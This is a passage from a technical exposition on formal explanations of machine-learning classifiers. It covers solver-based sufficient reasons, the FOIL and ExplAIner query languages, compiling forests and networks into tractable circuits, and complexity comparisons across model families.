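2. With G free, B and P still force trees 1 and 3 to vote "yes". The clauses are unsatisfiable, and the algorithm drops G.
3. With P free as well, the solver finds a "no" by turning P off, so the algorithm keeps P.
4. With W free instead, the clauses are unsatisfiable again, and the algorithm drops W.

The patient's sufficient reason, blocked arteries and chest pain, is a minimal unsatisfiable subset in solver terms. The clauses for the forest and the opposite decision are fixed, and the clauses for the patient's feature values are optional. The reason is a minimal set of optional clauses that conflicts with the fixed ones. Programs that extract such subsets existed long before anyone used them to explain classifiers.

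Finding a smallest reason takes more work than finding a minimal one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts the linear number of checks for a minimal reason with the hitting-set optimisation needed for a smallest one. This is the loop described earlier, in which the solver computes a smallest set that hits all the necessary reasons found so far and then tests it. Each round requires solving an optimisation problem, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

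Finding one sufficient reason for a decision is now routine for tree ensembles of ordinary size. In Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiments on boosted trees, a MaxSAT-based program found one for each of 3,755 decisions. It took 1.5 seconds per decision on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds, and never reached the five-minute limit. The mean is well above the median because a minority of hard decisions took up most of the time.

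In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva explained random forests of 100 trees on a laptop, and on all but three of their datasets computing a reason took less than a second on average. The slowest dataset had 64 features and ten classes, and its encoding had 36,708 variables and 70,224 clauses. A typical reason there took 64 solver calls, one per feature. About 35 of the calls found a counterexample, so the reason kept about 35 features. It took under three seconds to compute, but few people would find a reason with that many features helpful.

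### Writing the question as a formula

So far, each kind of question has needed its own program. Database users describe the data they want in a query language and leave the search to the system. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar language, called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), for classifiers with binary features and two classes.

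FOIL's variables stand for partial instances, which can leave features undefined (written ⊥). The language has two basic ingredients:

- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1, 1, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 0). Logicians say that y subsumes x or that x subsumes y, depending on the author, so the symbol is safer than the word.
- Pos(x) means that x is a full instance, with nothing undefined, and that the classifier puts it in the positive class.

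Everything else comes from combining these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). Their example is a bank that uses seven yes/no features, the fifth being whether the applicant has children and the sixth whether the applicant is married. To ask whether the bank could ever lend to a married applicant without children, one writes

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x).

A sufficient reason takes a few more steps. A partial instance is full if nothing extends it:

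Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → y ⊆ x).

All the ways of completing x are positive if

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y)).

AllNeg(x) is the same with ¬Pos(y) at the end. The values in y guarantee the decision on instance x if

Guarantees(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y)).

Finally, y is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of it guarantees the decision. With z ⊂ y for "z ⊆ y and z differs from y", this is

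SufficientReason(x, y) = Guarantees(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬Guarantees(x, z)).

For the three-input neuron and the instance (1, 1, 0), the formula is true of (1, 1, ⊥), (1, ⊥, 0) and (⊥, 1, 0), the same three reasons as before.

Users can also combine definitions to ask questions that nobody has written a program for. For example, Guarantees(u, y) ∧ Guarantees(v, y) is true when y guarantees the decisions on both u and v. The partial instance (1, 1, ⊥) guarantees the neuron's decisions on both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

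### Two limits of FOIL

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that FOIL is too weak to express that y is a smallest sufficient reason, even if the classifier is a decision tree. They also prove that FOIL is too powerful in another respect.

The proof uses a classifier whose features form two blocks. It outputs 1 if every feature in at least one block is on. When all features are on, the decision has two sufficient reasons, one for each block. The second block is a smallest reason if the blocks are equally long, but not if it is one feature longer than the first. A FOIL formula with a given depth of nested quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") cannot distinguish these two cases once the blocks are long enough, so every formula fails for some pair of blocks. FOIL can express whether one set of features contains another, but it cannot compare their sizes.

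Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of SAT calls cannot answer every FOIL query on decision trees, because FOIL's quantifiers can alternate without limit. A formula can express whether there is a setting of some features such that, for every setting of others, some setting of yet others leads to a "yes", and so on. On a decision tree, an innermost "for every" can be checked in polynomial time, but that removes only one alternation. For each level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is therefore hard for that level on decision trees.

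### The layers of ExplAIner

Arenas and colleagues address this problem with a language called ExplAIner. It adds a relation x ≼ y, which means that x defines at most as many features as y, and replaces the basic predicate Pos with AllPos and AllNeg. It also has three layers of restrictions on how formulas can use quantifiers.

The atomic layer contains every formula built from ⊆ and ≼ alone. These formulas describe partial instances, not the classifier, so they may use quantifiers freely. Their truth depends only on how many features have each pattern of values. For example, if x = (1, ⊥, 0, 0) and y = (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), one feature has the pattern (1, 1), one has (⊥, 1) and two have (0, ⊥). Here x ⊆ y is false because x defines the last two features and y does not. A formula with k free variables has $3^k$ such counts, and one can translate it in advance into a quantifier-free statement about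 them. For a fixed formula, checking that statement takes polynomial time.

The quantified layer adds AllPos and AllNeg. Its formulas can use "there is" over partial instances, but "for all" only over those with a single defined feature, of which there are 2n. They cannot negate a "there is". If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to check, every question in this layer is in NP, since the partial instances that satisfy the "there is" quantifiers serve as the certificate.

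The top layer allows "and", "or" and "not" between formulas of the quantified layer. For example, y is a smallest set of values that guarantees the decision on x if

Guarantees(x, y) ∧ ¬∃z (Guarantees(x, z) ∧ z ≺ y),

where z ≺ y means that z defines fewer features than y. The first part takes polynomial time. The second takes one solver call, whose answer the program then reverses. For the neuron and y = (1, 1, ⊥), the solver looks for a guarantee with at most one value, finds none, and so confirms that y is smallest.

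The number of solver calls depends only on the query. A query made of three quantified pieces needs three calls, however many features the classifier has, and the program combines the three answers. Each call may still take exponential time. The restrictions also prevent the quantifier alternation that makes FOIL so hard, because "not" can turn a whole "there is" into a "for all" but cannot put one unrestricted quantifier inside the other.

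ExplAIner can also express questions about single features, such as whether a feature appears in some sufficient reason. The formula for this question describes the same search that Huang and Marques-Silva gave to a SAT solver. But ExplAIner cannot count instances, so it cannot express approval rates or Shapley values.

### Finding an answer with Opt-FOIL

ExplAIner checks an answer that the user already has. Finding an answer can be harder, because a query can require an x for which no w of a certain kind exists, so the search for x contains a search for w. Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of NP-oracle calls is not enough to find answers to some ExplAIner queries on decision trees, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

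They therefore define a fragment called Opt-FOIL for finding explanations. A query has the form

min[φ(x), ρ(y, z)],

where φ is a formula of the quantified layer that describes acceptable answers, and ρ is a formula of the atomic layer that says when y is better than z. With φ as Guarantees and ρ as y ⊂ z, the query returns a sufficient reason. With y ≺ z, it returns a smallest one.

The algorithm first checks whether any acceptable answer exists. If so, it constructs one feature by feature, checking whether each feature can be 0, then whether it can be 1, and leaving it undefined if neither works. This takes at most 2n solver calls for n features. The algorithm then checks for a better answer, constructs it, and repeats until no better one exists. The ordering ρ, which ranks the answers, must not allow cycles. Arenas and colleagues prove that for any fixed ρ, a chain of successively better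 answers has at most polynomially many steps, so the total number of calls is polynomial.

A real solver returns a satisfying assignment along with its "yes", so there is no need to construct one feature by feature. In a search for a smallest reason over 100 features, each assignment defines fewer features than the one before. There can therefore be at most 101 assignments, and 102 calls are always enough, including the final "no".

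A user can change the order to ask for the nearest instance with a different decision or the farthest one with the same decision. They can also disregard a feature such as gender when comparing explanations.

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) implemented an earlier version of the language, for decision trees only. It encoded AllPos with one variable per node of the tree, which is true if some completion of the partial instance can reach that node, and added clauses that forbid reaching any negative leaf. Queries took seconds on trees with up to thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. One query on a tree with 500 leaves, trained on images of handwritten digits, showed that adding a single white pixel to a 3 changed its classification. Another showed that flipping every pixel of an 8 could leave its classification unchanged.

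The implementation covers only part of the language. The general polynomial-time method for atomic formulas has constants too large for practical use, so the researchers wrote a separate encoding for each relation they needed.

### Compiling first and then solving

The results for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL assume that AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. They do for a d-DNNF, but not for a random forest unless P = NP. On a d-DNNF, both condition the circuit, then AllNeg tests whether the result is unsatisfiable and AllPos tests whether it is valid. Compiling a forest into a d-DNNF therefore makes both languages available for it, with the solver searching among candidates and the circuit checking each one.

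The neuron's decision on A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 shows how this works for a smallest sufficient reason. Its "no" formula is

(¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C),

which is a DNNF. Let the variables K1, K2 and K3 mean that the explanation keeps the values of A, B and C. Keeping A = 1 makes ¬A false, and so on. The kept values guarantee the decision if they make the "no" formula unsatisfiable, which means that they must rule out all three terms:

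(K1 ∨ K2) ∧ (K1 ∨ K3) ∧ (K2 ∨ K3).

A MaxSAT solver satisfies these clauses with as few K's as possible and returns any two of the three features. The clauses are the decision's necessary reasons. Without a compiled circuit, the solver had to find them one at a time, with a new test of the neuron for each.

For a larger DNNF, the encoding adds a variable for each gate that represents whether the gate can still be true, and the clauses follow the one-pass satisfiability test. The number of clauses is linear in the size of the circuit. Compiling the formulas for both classes helps, because with only a "yes" d-DNNF, AllPos requires counting, which is awkward to express in clauses.

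After compilation, finding the smallest reason is still NP-complete on these circuits, but the search no longer needs a proof at each step.

### When compiling pays

The choice depends partly on what one wants to ask. The last column below assumes a decision-DNNF for each class:

| Question | Solver and clauses | Compiled circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values always lead to "yes"? | one call | one pass |
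| What is one sufficient reason? | one call per feature | one pass per feature |
| What is a smallest sufficient reason? | repeated optimisation and testing | one optimisation |
| What are all the sufficient reasons? | further calls for each reason | no calls, but possibly a long computation |
| How likely is a "yes", if features are independent? | beyond a SAT solver | one pass |

For the first two rows, solvers are usually faster unless there are a great many questions. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods handle forests with more trees than theirs, though usually to find a single explanation. The ann-thyroid dataset allows a rough comparison, because both groups trained forests of 100 trees with a depth limit of four on it. Ji and Darwiche's compilation took 2,228 seconds per class, while Izza and Marques-Silva's program found a sufficient reason in 0.13 seconds on average.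 At those speeds, compiling saves time only after about 20,000 decisions in a class. The two groups used different forests and computers, but the solver's time is from 2021, and a faster solver would raise that number.

Compiling starts to save time sooner for someone who wants every reason for a decision. A typical decision of the compiled forest had between three and four sufficient reasons and about as many necessary ones. Solvers that list one kind usually find the other along the way. If each of these seven explanations took 0.13 seconds, compiling would save time after about 2,500 decisions. A bank that retrains its classifier every month would have to explain that many decisions within the month, because the old circuit can't be used to explain the new classifier.

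If a compiler runs out of memory, there is no circuit to query, whereas a solver that runs out of time leaves only one query unanswered. For example, when Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the closest flips for boosted trees, the decisions that hit the time limit did not affect the rest.

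## Which questions stay tractable for which models

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, already have the structure that makes most queries fast, so polynomial-time algorithms can answer those queries without a compiler or solver. We can see how useful compilation is by comparing how hard the same questions are for different kinds of learned model.

### Nine questions, seven kinds of classifier

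In their 2021 study of two-class classifiers, Audemard and colleagues made this comparison for nine questions. Three concern a single decision:

- find a sufficient reason for it;
- list its closest flips;
- list the ways to switch off as many of the instance's features as possible without changing the decision.

The other six questions concern a whole class: counting its instances, listing them, testing whether a feature is mandatory or forbidden, testing whether it is irrelevant, testing whether the classifier is monotone in it, and measuring how far the class is from a prototype. For the listing questions, "tractable" means answerable with polynomial delay.

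All nine questions are tractable for decision trees. Unless P = NP, none is tractable for DNF formulas, random forests, boosted trees, networks with step activations, binarized networks or decision lists. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class.

The proof that finding a sufficient reason is hard starts with any CNF formula α and adds a new feature X. It constructs a classifier that outputs 1 when α is true and at least one feature, including X, is off, and outputs 0 otherwise. The decision to explain is the output 0 when every feature is on. If α is unsatisfiable, the classifier always outputs 0, so the only sufficient reason for this decision is the empty set. If α has a satisfying input, that input with X off gives output 1, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason. A fast method for finding sufficient reasons could therefore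 decide satisfiability by checking whether the reason is empty. The same classifier shows that finding a closest flip is hard, because a flip exists exactly when α is satisfiable.

The second step is to write the CNF formula as a classifier of each kind. We have already seen how to do this for forests and for networks with step activations, and a forest is a boosted ensemble with equal weights. A decision list needs one rule per clause. The three-input neuron, whose CNF formula is (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), becomes:

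1. If A and B are off, output 0.
2. If A is off and C is on, output 0.
3. If B is off and C is on, output 0.
4. Otherwise, output 1.

A neuron in a binarized network can't ignore an input by giving it weight zero, because its weights must be 1 or −1. Audemard and colleagues therefore feed in every feature twice, so that a neuron can cancel a feature by giving its two copies opposite weights. For DNF formulas, they rely on the fact that negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula, and that each question can be asked about either class.

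This step fails for decision trees, because a short CNF formula may need an enormous tree.

Audemard and colleagues conclude that decision trees are highly intelligible and that the other model families are not intelligible at all. This conclusion depends partly on which questions they list. Their list omits finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for decision trees.

### A neuron against a decision diagram

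*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) did include that question. It compared free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which include decision trees and OBDDs, with perceptrons (single neurons with a step activation) and multilayer perceptrons. The hidden neurons in the multilayer perceptrons use the ReLU activation, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) completed the corresponding results for tree ensembles and repaired a gap in earlier proofs about smallest sufficient reasons.

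| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | Tree ensemble | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can at most k changes flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do some k values guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the second level | complete for the second level |
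| How many instances with these values are positive? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Second level" refers to the polynomial hierarchy. The last two columns are identical, so by this measure the questions are as hard to answer for a random forest as for a neural network.

The first two columns contain a surprise. Perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams on the third question and harder on the fourth.

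A perceptron's smallest reasons are easy to find because each feature's effect on the weighted sum does not depend on the other features. On A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the three-input neuron's sum is 2.10 and its threshold is 0.52. Changing A lowers the sum by 1.15, changing C by 1.05, and changing B by 0.95. To find a smallest flip, we change the features in that order until the sum falls below the threshold. Changing A leaves 0.95, and changing C as well leaves −0.10, so two changes are needed.

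To find a smallest sufficient reason, we keep feature values one at a time, in the same order, and set all the other features to their least favourable values. Keeping only A = 1 gives a sum of 0.10, which is too low. Keeping C = 0 as well gives 1.15, so A ∧ ¬C is a smallest sufficient reason. A decision tree has no such ranking because a feature's effect depends on which branch the instance takes.

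Counting is also easier for an FBDD than for a perceptron, for a related reason. The paths through an FBDD divide the instances into separate groups, and an algorithm can add up the sizes of the groups. A perceptron has only its weights, and many combinations of features can reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting these combinations is #P-complete by a reduction from counting knapsack solutions, which are the ways to choose items whose total weight stays within a limit.

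The perceptron's disadvantage is smaller than it appears in the table. If the weights are small integers, an algorithm that tracks running sums can compute the exact count in polynomial time. Even with large weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer perceptrons.

### What "interpretable" could mean

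People often say that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Barceló and colleagues make this precise by calling one family more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls in a lower complexity class for that family. By this definition, FBDDs are more interpretable than multilayer perceptrons on every question in the table. Perceptrons are too, except on counting, where they tie with multilayer perceptrons. Neither FBDDs nor perceptrons are more interpretable than the other overall, so "more interpretable" means little unless the question is specified.

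Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, since most others concern what people can understand. Cooper and colleagues call a classifier interpretable if every decision has a short reason, and treat how quickly one can find that reason as a separate matter. A classifier can have either property without the other. If a perceptron takes a majority vote of 101 features, we can find a sufficient reason immediately, but it always contains 51 features. A forest that outputs "no" on every instance has the shortest possible reason for each decision, the empty set, yet confirming this for an arbitrary forest is coNP-complete.

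I think the complexity results are most useful as a guide to which algorithms are worth looking for. They describe the worst case, but Izza and Marques-Silva's solver usually explained forests of 100 trees in under a second. Audemard and colleagues also point out that their seven families can express every Boolean function, while classifiers people train in practice usually come from more restricted families, for which some questions may be easier.

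### Approximating, or limiting the size

Finding a change nearly as small as the smallest is often hard too. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove this in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, which also surveys what is known about finding the smallest change.

For forests, finding a change that flips the output and is within a fixed factor of the smallest is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability. Given a CNF formula α with n variables, we can add 100n new features and build a forest that outputs "yes" if α is true or all the new features are on. The starting instance makes α false and has all the new features off. If α is satisfiable, at most n changes give a "yes". If not, it takes 100n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 50 of the smallest change would therefore decide whether α is satisfiable. Adding more features extends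 the argument to any larger fixed factor.

Another option is to look for algorithms that are fast when some part of the problem is small. Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of both the size of the input, n, and a second number, k, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × $n^c$, where f can grow very fast but the exponent c doesn't depend on k. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two graph problems. Finding a vertex cover of at most k nodes takes time proportional to $2^k$ × n, which is about a million steps for k = 10 and n = 1,000. Searching for a clique of k nodes by trying every set of k takes about $n^k$ steps, or $10^{30}$ for the same k and n.

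Problems at least as hard as finding a clique, in this sense, are called W[1]-hard, and few theorists expect them to be fixed-parameter tractable.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to decision trees, decision lists and ensembles of them. In the table, "yes" means the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. "Partly" means it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed value of the parameter, but it is W[1]-hard or the complement of a W[1]-hard problem, so the exponent probably has to grow with the parameter. "No" means the problem is hard even when the parameter is a small constant.

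| Classifier | What is small | Sufficient reason | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | number of trees | partly | partly |
| Random forest | size of each tree | no | no |
| Random forest | number of trees, and of rarer-class leaves in each | yes | yes |
| Random forest | size of the explanation | no | partly |
| Decision list | number of rules | yes | yes |
| Decision list | length of each rule | no | no |
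| Decision list | length of each rule and size of the explanation | no | yes |

The questions remain hard for forests of small trees because a forest can have many trees. This is true even if no tree tests more than two features, and even if all the trees test their features in the same order.

Having few trees helps because we can merge them into a single tree. We attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. We then label each final leaf with the majority vote along its path. If each tree has 16 leaves, merging three gives at most 4,096 leaves, but merging ten can give about $10^{12}$.

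Ordyniak and colleagues show that this growth is hard to avoid by turning a clique problem into a forest. Suppose we want to choose one person from each of five teams so that all five know one another. For each of the ten pairs of teams, we build a tree that votes "yes" if the instance selects exactly one person from each of the two teams and those two people know each other. We then add nine trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 19 trees can vote "yes" only if all ten pair trees do, which requires five people, one from each team, who all know one another. A fixed-parameter algorithm for explaining forests with few trees would therefore give one for finding cliques.

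Ensembles of linear models are much harder to analyse than ensembles of trees. Bassan and colleagues find that every question they studied is already intractable for two linear models. For example, if one neuron fires when a weighted sum is at least t, and another fires when the same sum is at most t, both fire only when the sum is exactly t. Deciding whether any instance achieves this is NP-complete. As with a single neuron, this argument only works for large weights. If the weights are small integers, an OBDD can track both running sums.

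Limiting the size of an explanation makes it easier to find feature changes that alter the classifier's output, but not to find sufficient reasons. With 100 binary features, there are 161,700 ways to change three of them, and we can run the classifier on each. But checking even a sufficient reason of size zero requires proving that the classifier gives the same output on every instance.

For a decision list with short rules, we can search faster for the smallest change that flips the class. We pick a rule that gives the other class and change the features needed to make it apply. If an earlier rule still applies, we must break one of its conditions, so we try each in turn. With at most three conditions per rule and four changes, we try at most $3^4$ = 81 possibilities for each rule we pick.

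Without such limits, finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a decision list, even though a list may look simpler.

### One theorem for many explanations

The third and fifth rows of the table follow from a general theorem about circuits. Ordyniak and colleagues translate the classifier into a Boolean circuit, adding a majority gate to count the votes if the classifier is an ensemble. They then write each kind of explanation as a formula of monadic second-order logic, which allows "for all" and "there is" to range over sets (here, sets of gates) as well as single objects.

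First, a formula describes which sets of gates can be on together. An AND gate belongs to the set exactly when all its inputs do, an OR gate when at least one does, and a NOT gate when its input does not. A majority gate belongs when the number of its inputs in the set reaches a threshold. The standard logic can't express this condition, so Ordyniak and colleagues use an extension that can compare the size of a set with a number.

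A second formula expresses the condition that fixing the features in S guarantees the decision. It requires the output gate to keep its original value for every possible set of on-gates that agrees with the instance on S. Apart from a section for each majority gate, these formulas have the same length for every classifier, so the number of majority gates must be limited.

A theorem by Bergougnoux and colleagues then gives an algorithm that finds the smallest S satisfying the formula. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's rank-width, a measure of how complicated its wiring is. Circuits with tree-like wiring have low rank-width, even if they are very large.

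Ordyniak and colleagues bound the rank-width for a forest by counting the leaves of whichever class is rarer in each tree. Each of these leaves becomes one AND gate, and without those gates the circuit's wiring is a tree. If the forest has L such leaves in total, the rank-width is at most 3 × $2^L$. For a forest of ten trees with four such leaves each, the bound is about three trillion, so the theorem shows which limits matter but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

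Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity to compare networks of different depths. Ordinary complexity classes can't distinguish these networks, because the questions already reach their maximum complexity with a few layers. If the parameter is the number of input changes and the weights have few digits, finding changes that flip the output is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result assumes that the levels of a certain hierarchy of parameterized classes are all different.

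### Where the difficulty goes

After a neural network is compiled into an FBDD, three of the four questions in the earlier complexity table can be answered in polynomial time, and finding a smallest sufficient reason drops from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP. The running times now depend on the size of the FBDD, which can be exponentially larger than the network, so the hardness results for networks still hold.

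A standard argument shows that spending more time on compilation can't avoid the growth in general. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses of three literals on different variables. Each clause gets a switch, and a formula requires every clause whose switch is on to be true. A forest can represent this formula with one small tree per clause, plus trees that always vote "no".

Suppose someone compiles the forest into a DNNF. We could then use that single circuit to solve any 3-SAT problem on those 100 variables by setting the switches to select the problem's clauses and running the one-pass satisfiability test. If the size of these circuits grew only polynomially with the number of variables, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider very unlikely. The circuits therefore probably have to grow faster than that, even with unlimited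 time to compile them.

The growth is certain for OBDDs, SDDs and structured d-DNNFs, because Berkholz and Micun's expander formulas can also be written as forests whose trees each test at most two features.

Decision trees can be far larger still. Cooper and colleagues show that if a DNF formula has k terms of k literals each and no variable appears twice, any DNF formula for its negation needs at least $k^k$ terms. In a decision tree for the original formula, the paths to the "no" leaves form a DNF formula for the negation, so the tree has at least $k^k$ such leaves. With k = 10, that is ten billion, while an OBDD that checks the terms one after another needs only 100 nodes. All nine of Audemard and colleagues' questions are easy for decision trees partly because a function has to be fairly simple to fit in a tree of reasonable size.

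Trained classifiers can still have small compiled forms. The forests in the hardness proofs encode formulas clause by clause, and nearly half of their trees always vote "no", which is unlikely in a forest trained on data. When trees test the same features, most combinations of their leaves are impossible. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about $10^{120}$ combinations, but if they use only ten yes/no features, the merged tree needs at most 1,024 leaves. The compiled form of Ji and Darwiche's iris forest also stayed small because the forest uses only four features.

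Short reasons also guarantee a small compiled form. If every decision has a sufficient reason with at most three features, Cooper and colleagues' bound means that each class formula can be written as a DNF with at most $3^3$ = 27 terms, even with thousands of features. This DNF is already a DNNF. But a small form can still take a long time to find. For example, a forest that always outputs "no" compiles to the constant "false", but recognising such a forest is coNP-complete.

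## What has been compiled, and how far the method reaches

Some trained neural networks have small compiled forms. Shi and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, and it reached 98.74% accuracy. They compiled it into an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, which gives the network's output on all $2^{256}$ possible images.

### A network that reads digits

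The network sweeps a 3-by-3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, which produces a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones. A 2-by-2 filter sweeps across that grid, also in steps of two, and produces a 3-by-3 grid. A final neuron computes the output from these nine values. If each filter position counts as a neuron, the network has 59 neurons. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so on this description the network has 25 weights and biases.

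Shi and colleagues swapped in the step functions only after training, because training follows slopes and a step function is flat almost everywhere. They don't report how much the swap reduced accuracy.

For one image of a zero, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. For one image of a one, it is two white pixels in the centre and three patches of black pixels to the left and right. These reasons make the network easy to fool. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels from the zero and filled in the rest of the image so that it looked like a one. The network still classified it as a zero, as the sufficient reason guarantees. They also made an image that looked like a zero but was classified as a one, and got similar results with other pairs of digits.

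The SDD also shows how each pixel can affect the decision. Most pixels are monotone or anti-monotone, so turning one on can only push the decision in one direction. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's overall behaviour is fairly simple.

Some pixels have no effect on the output. The filters move in steps of two with no padding at the edges, so the last three rows and columns, which contain 87 of the 256 pixels, never reach it. That much follows from the architecture alone, but a second block of unused pixels, nearer the middle, shows up only in the compiled form. These pixels feed just one of the nine values that the final neuron receives, and that value never changes the network's output, like the input D with weight 0.40 that we added to the three-input neuron earlier.

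The two networks that tell ones from twos had similar accuracy but very different average robustness. The more robust network compiles to an SDD of 1,298 nodes and the less robust one to an SDD of 203, so a small compiled form is not a sign of a good classifier. Shi and colleagues also used robustness to sort the test images. The most robust images show what the network treats as typical of a digit, while images whose classification can be changed by a single pixel may be odd examples or point to a weakness in the network.

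The study shows that one can answer questions about every possible input to a trained network with hundreds of inputs. It also shows that a network can score well on a test set using a rule that has little to do with the shapes of digits. It doesn't show that larger networks work the same way. Separating zeros from ones is easy, and three pixels may be enough only because there are just two digits. A network that recognises ten digits, or objects in photographs, might have far longer reasons.

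Shi and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations help people. Someone who sees the three white pixels might predict the network's behaviour better than someone who sees a heat map of important pixels, or might wrongly conclude that the network looks for those pixels in every zero. An experiment with users could settle this question, which a proof of the explanation's correctness does not address.

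### What rounding and replacement lose

The digit network could be compiled exactly because it was small, its inputs were binary, its neurons had step activations, and each neuron had few inputs. When a neuron has many inputs, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments with single neurons of 256 inputs, its weights must also have few digits.

Numeric inputs to decision trees and forests can be discretized without loss, because these models only compare each feature with fixed thresholds, though Darwiche mentions forests where the resulting features have thousands of values. Most neural networks are further from meeting the conditions, since they take in real numbers and pass them between layers. To compile such a network, one must first either quantize it (store its numbers at lower precision) and replace its activations, or train a simpler surrogate to imitate it.

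Quantization can break a guarantee even in a single neuron. For example, a four-input neuron that fires when 2A + B + C − D ≥ 2 will fire when only A is on, but not when only B is on. If we allow only the weights 1 and −1, the natural replacement is A + B + C − D with a new threshold. The sum is then 1 in both cases, so no threshold can separate them.

The best available thresholds are 1 and 2, and each gives the wrong output on 3 of the 16 instances. The original neuron always fires when A is on and D is off. This is still true with a threshold of 1, but not with a threshold of 2. However, a threshold of 1 also lets B alone make the neuron fire, which it could not do in the original.

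Some guarantees still hold for the original neuron if we can bound the effect of rounding. Suppose rounding changes the neuron's weighted sum by at most δ on any input. We can compile two versions of the rounded neuron, a strict one with the threshold raised by δ and a lenient one with it lowered by δ. The original fires whenever the strict version does, and the lenient version fires whenever the original does. If a set of feature values guarantees that the strict version fires, it also guarantees that the original fires.

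For 256 binary inputs with weights rounded to the nearest hundredth, δ is at most 1.28. If many inputs have sums close to the threshold, the two versions will often give different outputs, and the method will prove little. The problem is worse in a network, where uncertainty about one layer's outputs adds to the uncertainty about the next.

A surrogate trained by imitation usually comes with no such limit, so a rule that holds for every input to the surrogate may fail for the original. If an input breaks a rule in the surrogate, running it through the original can still confirm a violation there. And if the two classifiers disagree with probability at most ε, their probabilities of a positive decision differ by at most ε, as in Chubarian and Turán's approximate diagrams. But this bound requires establishing ε, and agreement on a test set only gives an estimate of it for similar inputs.

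### Binarized networks

One way to avoid these losses is to train and deploy a network that is already discrete, such as a binarized network, whose weights and activations are 1 or −1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compiles such networks into OBDDs.

In a binarized network, inputs and weights are either 1 or −1, so the product of an input and its weight is 1 if the two match and −1 if they don't. A neuron therefore fires exactly when enough of its inputs match their weights. The network also rescales each sum using real numbers, but the next layer receives only the sign of the result, so the rescaling can only move the threshold or reverse the comparison. Each neuron becomes a condition of the form "at least k of these n literals are true".

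The three-input neuron, for example, fires when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. Zhang and colleagues' diagram for such a condition is a grid in which each node represents the number of literals found true and the number found false so far. It has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which for k = 2 and n = 3 gives the four-node OBDD shown earlier. Even with 784 inputs, the diagram has at most about 154,000 nodes.

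The difficulty again comes from combining neurons. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognise all ten digits in shrunken black-and-white images, and allowed eight hours to compile each one for every possible input:

| Pixels | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Compilation time | OBDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | almost none | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 0.78 seconds | 18,864 |
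| 16 | 96 | 25.14% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 25 | 27.12% | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | over 8 hours | not finished |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so none of the fully compiled networks was much use as a classifier. The number of inputs is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to compile. Shi and colleagues' network has 256 inputs, but none of its neurons takes more than nine values, whereas each first-layer neuron in the network that failed here takes all 64 pixels.

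For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compile only the images within a few pixel flips of a chosen image, as Shih did. To check a larger distance, they compile just the additional images and add them to the existing diagram. They report that Shih's learning method took 403 seconds to cover six flips on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, while their tool took about three seconds on a larger network.

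With this restriction, compilation could handle 784-pixel images and networks with 200 hidden neurons in four layers. It took about seven minutes on average for up to five flips and about three hours for up to six. About 300 trillion images are within six flips, out of a total of $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

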